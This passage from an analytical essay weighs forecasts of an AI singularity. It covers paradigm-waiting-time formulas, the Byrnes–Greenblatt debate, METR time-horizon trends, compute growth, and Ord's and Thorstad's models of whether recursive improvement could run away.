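Modis extended the milestones along an exponential curve, which put the next ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and infinite change before the end of 2023. That forecast has plainly failed. An S-curve fitted the same data slightly better and put the next milestone in 2033. If the arrival of capable LLMs in the early 2020s counts as a milestone on the scale of the internet, that date was about ten years too late.

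Kurzweil would not accept the exponential version as his own forecast. He had called a similar extension of his chart "utterly invalid" and said that the chart showed only that paradigm shifts had sped up in the past. If memory and selection produced the crowding on the chart, it does not show that either. The record of computer speeds and prices is much better evidence because it describes real machines.

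### A waiting time for the next paradigm

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Alexander answers people who say that LLMs can never become AGI, and that AGI is too far away to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. He disputes that needing a new paradigm makes AGI that distant. His argument doesn't depend on cosmic milestones or a law of acceleration.

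He first asks how new the paradigm has to be, or how far back in the family tree of AI systems AGI would branch off from today's chatbots. His landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind LLMs) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and long chains of reasoning in 2024. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, as the brain does, and probably deep learning. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say that the field went wrong with LLMs, so the missing advance might be about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.

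To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. One way to derive the numbers comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Suppose that the last comparable advance came n years ago and that today is a random moment in the gap before the next. Let f be the fraction of the gap that has passed, so that the whole gap is n/f years long. The next advance comes within t years if n/f is no more than n + t, or in other words if f is at least n/(n + t). Since f is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the probability is

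1 − n/(n + t) = t/(n + t).

The probability reaches 25% after n/3 years, 50% after n years, and 90% only after 9n years, so very long waits remain possible. Alexander calculated the waits for the transformer and deep learning. The first and last rows of the table apply the same formula to other landmarks on his list.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago (n) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance by 2045 |
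|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 90% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 68% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 54% |
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 24% |

Alexander's main point is that a 25% chance within three to five years is close to the AGI timeline of many people who believe in LLMs. Someone who insists that a new paradigm is needed therefore has no good reason to ignore the next few years.

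### How much the formula can bear

The physicist Carlton Caves objected to Gott's rule in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. He showed that the rule always holds for someone who knows that a process is under way but not how long it has been going on, and that it has no predictive power in that situation. Once you know the age, you also need to consider how long such processes usually last. *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) restates the result as a rule that, after n years, the probability of waiting another t years is proportional to how common total durations of n + t years are. This gives Alexander's formula only if durations twice as long are a quarter as common, which is a reasonable assumption for someone who has no idea whether such gaps last months or centuries.

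Different versions of Lindy's law give different probabilities. In another version, the average remaining wait is proportional to the time already passed. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, derives the resulting distribution. If the average remaining wait equals n, the number of years already passed, the probability that the wait ends within t more years becomes 1 − (n/(n + t))². For the transformer, the median wait then falls from nine years to less than four. Alexander's formula has no finite average wait, because it assigns so much probability to very long waits.

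The choice of landmark matters even more. The median wait is two years if a step like the one in 2024 is enough, but 59 years if the next paradigm has to be as fundamental as multilayer networks. People who disagree about how novel the next paradigm must be will therefore get different dates from the formula, which doesn't help decide how much novelty is needed.

Since 1967, the gaps between landmarks on Alexander's list have been 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. Kurzweil would see acceleration in these numbers. Modis thinks product life cycles shorten as a technology nears the end of its large S-curve, so he could take the same numbers as a sign of exhaustion. Or the gaps may shrink only because the list includes smaller steps nearer the present, as Modis suspected of his own milestones.

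The formula also gives the wait for one advance. Hassabis spoke of "one or two more breakthroughs", and if two must come in succession, the probability becomes

(t/(n + t))².

This is exact if advances come at random but at a steady, unknown average rate. For n = 9, there is a 25% chance of one advance within three years and of two within nine. The median wait is nine years for one advance and about 22 for two. Starting in 2026, Hassabis's "one or two" therefore gives a median date of 2035 for one advance and about 2048 for two.

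An advance as big as the transformer also may not be the one that AGI needs. Critics of LLMs think the transformer itself led in the wrong direction. Suppose that each such advance has an even chance of being the right one. Assuming the same steady rate, the probability is then t/(2n + t), which is equivalent to doubling n. This puts the 25% date six years away and the median 18. These dates are still not reassuringly distant, so Alexander's conclusion holds even under fairly pessimistic assumptions. It would fail if AGI required four or five separate breakthroughs, because with four, even the 25% date is about 22 years away.

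Alexander anticipated the objection that the easiest discoveries come first. He thinks fields usually compensate by attracting more researchers, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown very fast, and AI is starting to contribute to the research, so he expects the next paradigm to come sooner than the formula suggests. But his argument assumes that those researchers are looking for new paradigms, and most of them may be improving LLMs instead.

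He also considered the delay between inventing a paradigm and putting it to use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centers now exist. A shorter delay is plausible for a new kind of deep learning that runs on the same chips. A method that had to learn through robots could take longer, because large data centers do not supply years of physical experience.

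One of Alexander's readers made a more general complaint in the Astral Codex Ten comments, that AGI forecasters rarely compare their arguments with the many failed technological forecasts of the past or explain why the same blind spots could not affect them. The waiting-time formula partly answers this complaint, since it uses very little information about AI and has heavy tails. But the complaint can still be made against all of Alexander's reasons for expecting a shorter wait than the formula gives.

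### Starting where LLMs stop

Alexander's second argument, which he thinks is subtler, is that new paradigms have let scaling continue in the past after an old paradigm stopped turning more computing power into better results. LLMs still improve with scale, so companies have little reason to risk money on something else. If LLMs stall, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try out proposals they already have. Progress would then resume where LLMs stopped and continue at the old rate. So a forecaster could extrapolate from LLMs even if they never become AGI.

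Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release, may be an example of a proposal already waiting. Several of his readers thought it was the missing ability. One suggested that companies neglect it because they replace their models every few months, and a copy that had learned on the job at one customer's office would have to start again after each upgrade. If scaling stalled, continual learning would become much more attractive. Other readers doubted that developers could add it to an LLM at all.

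This argument is hard to reconcile with the waiting-time formula. If companies will not seriously look for a new paradigm until LLMs stall, we can learn little from the years since 2017 about how long a serious search would take. The search could take much less than nine years, because thousands of well-funded researchers would all work on the problem at the same time. It could also take longer if the money spent on LLMs has left the alternatives undeveloped, as LeCun fears.

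The history on Alexander's own list is also mixed. Forty-three years passed between multilayer networks and modern deep learning, and neural networks were out of favor for much of that time. Researchers then had far smaller computers and budgets than today's, so a gap that long may be less likely now. Still, a stalled field can have plenty of proposals and no way to tell which is right.

The claim that progress would resume at the same rate is the least secure part of this reply. Chips with different designs can still be compared by calculations per dollar, but a new kind of AI might be better than LLMs at some tasks and much worse at others. It might take years to catch up with LLMs, or it might overtake them very quickly.

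### Byrnes's sudden paradigm

Byrnes expects a new paradigm to overtake LLMs quickly. He argued in 2025 that LLMs will never become superintelligent, whatever further training they receive. As an example, he said they couldn't found a company and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. People can do this, so some learning algorithm makes it possible. He thinks researchers will eventually find a similar one, probably in 5 to 25 years, though he stresses that nobody knows. In support of the shorter estimate, he pointed out that GPT-4 came only five years after the first LLMs, and that deep learning was a marginal field as recently as 2012.

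Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he sees it as one fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts with random settings. Its design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also specifies the rest of the body. Evolution had little time to change that design after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that LLMs lack.

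The argument resembles Kurzweil's argument from the size of the genome, but Byrnes draws a more alarming conclusion. He guesses that training such a system to human level would take a thousandth of the computation used for LLMs in 2022. If GPT-4 is the benchmark, that is about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed could perform them in a little over three weeks, so a small group could afford it.

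Byrnes also thinks that very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, would separate the first version that looks like a step toward AGI from superintelligence. Fifteen people could do thirty person-years of research in two years. He says that *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress with LLMs, implies millions of person-years for the same step.

The figure is low mainly because the two kinds of AI learn differently. LLMs imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but, in Byrnes's view, also limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself from the start. For a long time it would look worse than LLMs, and few people would pay attention. By the time it could do something impressive that LLMs could not, it would already have nearly everything it needed. Byrnes compares such a system to AlphaZero, a program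 that learned Go and chess from scratch by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human was hard, but going far beyond it took little extra work.

Once a machine had matched a person, developers could also make it larger and faster, and let copies of it share what they had learned. Byrnes sees nothing that would slow this stage down. If researchers got stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in about 100,000 existing papers on the brain.

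### Would weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a new paradigm would first appear in a weaker form. Early versions would be inefficient, and developers would combine them with LLMs where that helped and run them on the biggest computers available. Greenblatt therefore expects that someone with a large data center will train a system that can automate much of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

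He does not think a simple core makes development quick either. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but getting them to their present level took many years. Go programs also took years to pass through the range of human ability, and imitating human players got them most of the way. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more computing power. For AI at the level of top human experts, he expects much smaller gains from each tenfold increase in computing power. At his suggested rate, a gap as wide as the one in Go would take about 40,000 times more computing power.

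Byrnes answered that mixing in imitation would hold a brain-like system back. In his example, a person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, whereas an LLM trained on the remark learns to produce it in similar situations. Greenblatt replied that people do learn by imitation, though less than LLMs do, and that machines can learn more from it because they take in far more data. For example, LLMs trained on large amounts of other people's code become better at programming in general. He thinks what matters is whether developers can find any way to use such data in the new system, even if the brain's own algorithm could not use it directly.

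Another participant argued that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Engineers who rediscovered some of those parts should then get some of the benefit. Someone else replied that inventors developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

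Greenblatt has the stronger case on the historical record. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise enormous profits. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, which show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but not that a neglected idea can go from useless to overwhelming in two years. The cortex is evidence that a powerful learning algorithm exists, but it doesn't tell us how much of the work of finding one comes before it looks promising and how much comes after. One participant asked Byrnes why there should be a lot of work before that point and hardly any afterward.

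If Greenblatt is right, a new paradigm would show up in ordinary measures of AI progress, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete, and forecasters could revise their dates as the paradigm improved. If Byrnes is right, they would have almost no warning. Premise 3 would then remain true until a year or two before superintelligence, and the lack of a date would be a reason to prepare early.

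## The reply that present trends are enough

Some forecasters think the ordinary measures of AI progress are already rising so fast that a singularity would not require a new paradigm. They reject premise 1 of the objection, that present methods cannot produce the AI a singularity requires.

People who give this reply expect developers to keep finding incremental new training techniques at roughly the rate of recent years. Hardly any of them think that making today's LLMs bigger would be enough. The reply requires LLMs to become able to do most AI research, but not to become superintelligent themselves. Machines that could do that research could make whatever further discoveries were necessary, much as in Good's argument.

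### Forecasts from existing methods

In November 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a blog post called *Prosaic AI Alignment*. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He thought a large neural network might reproduce the quick, intuitive part of human thinking. Developers could then add simple mechanisms for memory and attention and train the whole system with some form of reinforcement learning. He considered this plausible and mainly wanted safety researchers to prepare for it. Researchers would still have had to make some of the learning methods then under discussion work much better, and the transformer did not exist until 2017.

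Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that his forecast of AI progress "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He estimated that the computing power behind the leading models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were worth another factor of three, which together had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing power every year. He expected the four years after GPT-4 to bring another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. On that basis, he thought models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

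Aschenbrenner's straight-line projection depends on a good deal of invention, though. He assumed that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, that developers would find a way to keep making progress when they ran out of new text for training, and that they would turn chatbots into agents able to work on a problem for weeks. OpenAI's o1, a step toward such agents, came out three months after he published his projection.

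*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is more specific about the inventions. In its scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in early 2027 and superintelligent around the end of that year. The superhuman programmer depends on two breakthroughs, which a fictional company makes with the help of earlier AI agents. One lets a model pass its thoughts forward as long lists of numbers, which carry more information than the words it writes to itself. The other efficiently trains a model to do quickly what it could previously do only with a lot of computation. Both would be changes within deep learning, and researchers had already published early versions of them.

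So these forecasts all expect invention to continue as part of the normal output of a large research field, while critics treat it as a gap in the forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the clearest defense of the forecasters' view. It argues that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which AI is already good at.

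Anthropic supports the argument with several benchmarks. Scores on SWE-bench, where a model has to fix real software bugs, rose from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20% to nearly 100% in fifteen months. Anthropic also gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

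It is hard to extrapolate from SWE-bench or CORE-Bench because scores cannot exceed 100%. Scores on every successful benchmark of this kind eventually follow an S-curve, whatever happens to AI itself. Forecasters needed a measure without a ceiling, and most settled on the length of tasks that AI can complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

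The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

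METR then runs each model six times on every task, checks the results for cheating, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits it separately for each model. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour task.

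A 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5, for instance, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend up to November 2026

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the results carried over to real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the *AI 2027* team later called the measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

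The pace has since increased. Anthropic puts the doubling time at about four months and gives three of its own models as examples:

- Claude Opus 3, March 2024: 4 minutes
- Claude Sonnet 3.7, a year later: about an hour and a half
- Claude Opus 4.6, a year after that: 12 hours

In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March, Cotra had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

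*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 with a new set of longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew from 12 hours in February to 40 in about September. That is 1.7 doublings in seven months, almost exactly what a four-month doubling time predicts.

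The individual horizons are much less certain than this agreement suggests. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, only 31 of the 228 were eight hours or longer, and it had measured human times for five of those. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of the human times in the November update are also estimates.

The doubling time is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis in several ways, allowing for errors in the human times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. The check could not rule out that more skilled people had attempted METR's harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time too.

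Another worry is that each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the fast growth after early 2024 may have come from crossing this easy stretch. Anthropic's examples fit that explanation, because its models' horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second. But the second year started beyond the easy stretch, and its 8-fold gain is still a doubling every four months.

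### From half a day to a working year

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. To grow from 12 hours to 2,000, the horizon has to increase 167-fold, which takes about 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167). That would take about 30 months if each doubling takes four months, or about 52 months at the older rate of seven. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, AI would succeed at year-long software tasks half the time by the summer of 2028 or by the middle of 2030.

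The November figures give a slightly earlier date, the spring of 2028. From 40 hours, only 5.6 doublings remain, and at 3.6 months each they take about 20 months from September 2026.

Errors in the starting point change the date relatively little. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, the wait at the faster rate is 34 months instead of 30. If it was 66 hours, the top of the interval, the wait is 20 months. A twelvefold uncertainty therefore moves the date by a little over a year. The doubling time matters far more, and it also has to stay constant for years. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. METR does not fit an S-curve to the data, because growth has not slowed and the ceiling would be as arbitrary as the ones Modis got for world population.

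The extrapolation also assumes that a 50% success rate is enough. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests a simple way to calculate how requiring a higher success rate would shorten the horizon. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon, so its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by h. The table applies this formula to a model with a 12-hour horizon.

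| Required success rate | Longest task now | Doublings to a working year | Months at the faster rate | Months at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 7.4 | 30 | 52 |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 9.0 | 36 | 63 |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 10.1 | 40 | 71 |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 13.5 | 54 | 94 |

Raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% adds only about six months at the faster rate. Even 99% adds only two years, though that is a long delay for someone who expects a singularity in 2028. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80%, which supports treating the higher standard as a delay.

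Some research can tolerate a low success rate because a computer can check the results, so an agent can try five times and keep whatever works. If the attempts were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed 97% of the time. The real gain is smaller, since GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. When no good check exists, someone still has to work out which of the five answers is right.

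### Test tasks and real work

Critics most often attack the assumption that METR's tasks resemble real work. METR itself warns against reading the horizon as if they did. A two-hour task in its set would take a new hire two hours, but someone who already knows the project might need much less time. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result rather than just whether it passed the tests.

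Software might also be a special case. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), who doubts that growth will ever become vertical, compares the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The comparison uses the task length beyond which agents fall below 80% success on employees' real work. According to Faisal, that length was 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high for both companies.

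If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would follow the same exponential five doublings later, or 20 months at the faster rate. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, real work is on a slower trend, and nobody can use METR's doubling time to calculate when AI will be able to do it.

Four months is a short period, however, and employees do not assign a fixed set of tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents longer and more complex work as the agents improve, which can keep the measured success rate down. Also, if more than a fifth of the requests are impossible or too vague, no agent can reach the 80% standard at any task length. Still, in the same data, more than half of the successful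 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

The gap is widest where the work calls for judgment. In a June report, METR (2026) found that when progress is easy to verify, agents finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they are significantly weaker at strategic judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI that its staff could use. The staff did not consider any of the designs good enough. But they rated the best model "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they had rated every model "clearly below the bar". The models are therefore improving at this too, though METR has too few such tasks to say how fast.

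Anthropic accepts that more computing power and data might not give AI the judgment of a great researcher, and that further progress would then require a new idea, perhaps an architecture that replaces the transformer. It considers this unlikely, because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve so far. This disagreement with the critics is much narrower than the one Allen and Greaves started. Both sides can accept that LLMs will soon carry out very long projects, and still disagree about whether they will learn to choose good projects without a new paradigm.

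### Computing power

The extrapolation also assumes that the resources behind AI progress keep growing, and computing power is the easiest of these to measure. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power behind the leading models was growing threefold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 16-fold over the 30 months of the faster extrapolation and more than a hundredfold over the 52 months of the slower one. Chips improve, so spending does not have to rise by as much, but companies would still need far more money, electricity and factory capacity than they use now. Anthropic concedes that chip production or the electricity grid may be the real constraint.

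Time horizons could grow more slowly even if computing power keeps growing at the same rate, because their recent growth probably comes partly from developers shifting computing power to reinforcement learning. Developers used little of their computing power for reinforcement learning before o1, so they could then increase that amount much faster than the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does.

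Slower growth in computing power would not end the trend, but it could delay the dates considerably. If computing power took twice as long to double, and the horizon's doubling time rose in proportion from four months to eight, the horizon would reach a working year in 59 months instead of 30.

### AI that does most AI research

The working year matters to people who hold this view because few AI research projects take one person longer. If an AI system could finish such projects, thousands of copies working at once would do most AI research. The companies have set goals on a similar schedule. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, shortly before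 the date the November figures imply.

They expect progress to accelerate from there, and some think the acceleration has already begun. METR used internal data to examine this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation from there leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, so that each gain in research speed helps produce the next.

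## The view that runaway growth is the weak premise, with or without a new paradigm

Cotra's calculation depends on the acceleration compounding. If AI doubles the speed of AI research only once, each year brings twice as much progress as before, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. The time-horizon trend doesn't establish a singularity either, because exponential growth never becomes infinite. Forecasting a singularity requires a further premise about feedback, that better AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvements.

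Some skeptics think the weak premise is that growth will run away. They can doubt it even if they grant that LLMs will soon do most AI research or that someone will find a new paradigm.

### When feedback leads to infinity

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that many models of this feedback share:

Ȧ = kAʳ

A is the capability of AI, Ȧ is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall speed. The exponent r determines how much each gain in capability speeds up further gains. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress, and growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

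Suppose that k is 1 and A starts at 1. When r is not exactly 1, the solution is

A(t) = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r)).

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

At time 1, the highest value is less than a quarter above the lowest. By time 5, one curve has reached 32, another about 148, and the third has diverged. Divergence occurs at time 1/(r − 1), which is 5 if r is 1.2, 20 if r is 1.05, and 100 if r is 1.01. Predicting a date this way therefore requires knowing r very precisely.

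Economists get r from a model of research by Charles Jones:

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ is at most 1 and reflects what economists call "stepping on toes", where doubling the number of people working at once less than doubles their output because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. β is positive and reflects "fishing out", where ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a constant number of human researchers, β keeps growth slower than exponential.

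Now let AI do the research, and let A be the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and adding the exponents gives

r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth therefore reaches infinity if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6, a β of 0.4 gives the exploding column of the table and a β of 0.8 gives the slowest one. Many papers instead report the ratio λ/β, often called the "return" to research, which is the number of times the software doubles each time total research effort doubles. An explosion requires a return above 1.

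Ord notes that this model describes a growing workforce of AI researchers that never become more intelligent. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

### Why each round has to get shorter

Growth can be faster than exponential and still never reach infinity. In general, let the rate of progress be any positive function f(A). Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

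t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting value of A to infinity.

A singularity occurs only if this sum is finite. It is finite for A^1.2 but infinite for A log A. With A log A, a quantity that starts at 10 reaches about 520 at time 1 and 24 million at time 2, but it remains finite at every later time. Ord found that Kurzweil preferred an equation of this form, which fits Kurzweil's insistence that growth rates will stay finite.

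These equations also assume that every tiny gain feeds back at once. In practice, developers have to train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. Each round adds only a finite amount to A, so A can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit before it. The generation time must therefore shrink toward zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. But the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, grows without limit, so they never produce a singularity, however much each round achieves.

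Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a simple case in 1985. If AI researchers run on the computers they improve, each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four years. But suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. After four years, the computers are 64 times faster than at the start. Their speed then doubles every month, increasing about 4,000-fold over the following year.

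Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving the model's training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while the rounds get shorter, continue exponentially at machine speed, and then level off.

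*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats the length of the development cycle as a limit on how fast gains can build on one another. In its model, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying when companies share improvements, even if no single company is self-amplifying.

Ord's result counts against a literal singularity but is not very reassuring otherwise. He points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve, people would have to absorb a decade of progress every year. That might well qualify as a singularity in the ordinary sense.

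He also warns against reading too much into measurements. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on f(A) at all higher values of A, so measuring r over a few years can't settle the question. Some measures can also become infinite without much happening. A model that never failed at tasks like METR's would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

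### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, so his objection doesn't rely on the limits of LLMs. He doubts that machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, because growth would have to stay exponential or faster throughout that very large increase. Rapid growth often doesn't last. For example, a well-known model from 1960 extended the hyperbolic growth of world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The actual population is a little over 8 billion.

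Thorstad's first reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up Moore's law only by spending far more on it. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because although they may read faster and remember more than people, the easy discoveries will already have been made.

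He is right that returns diminish, but β already accounts for this in the growth equations, and the outcome depends on how β compares with λ. His own example of chips seems to support the other side. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. The return was therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If better chips had automatically supplied the researchers for the next generation, progress would have accelerated. However, this calculation attributes all the progress to research, even though the industry also had to build increasingly expensive factories.

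The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the same history but, according to Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, argued as if roughly constant effort had produced each doubling. Thorstad's correction weakens that argument, though a return of 5 would still be more than enough for an explosion.

Thorstad's second reason is bottlenecks. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Mining, building factories and generating electricity all take time, and a single slow step can hold up everything else. This is a strong argument against infinite growth, but it allows a tenfold acceleration. The ceiling also rises as the slow part shrinks. If it falls from a tenth of the work to a hundredth, the process can become a hundred times faster. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) treats the share of research tasks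 that AI performs as one of three things that decide how far AI speeds up a field, along with how productive AI is at those tasks and how strong the bottlenecks are.

Thorstad also argues that large gains in hardware bring only modest gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which computing power rose exponentially while performance rose linearly.

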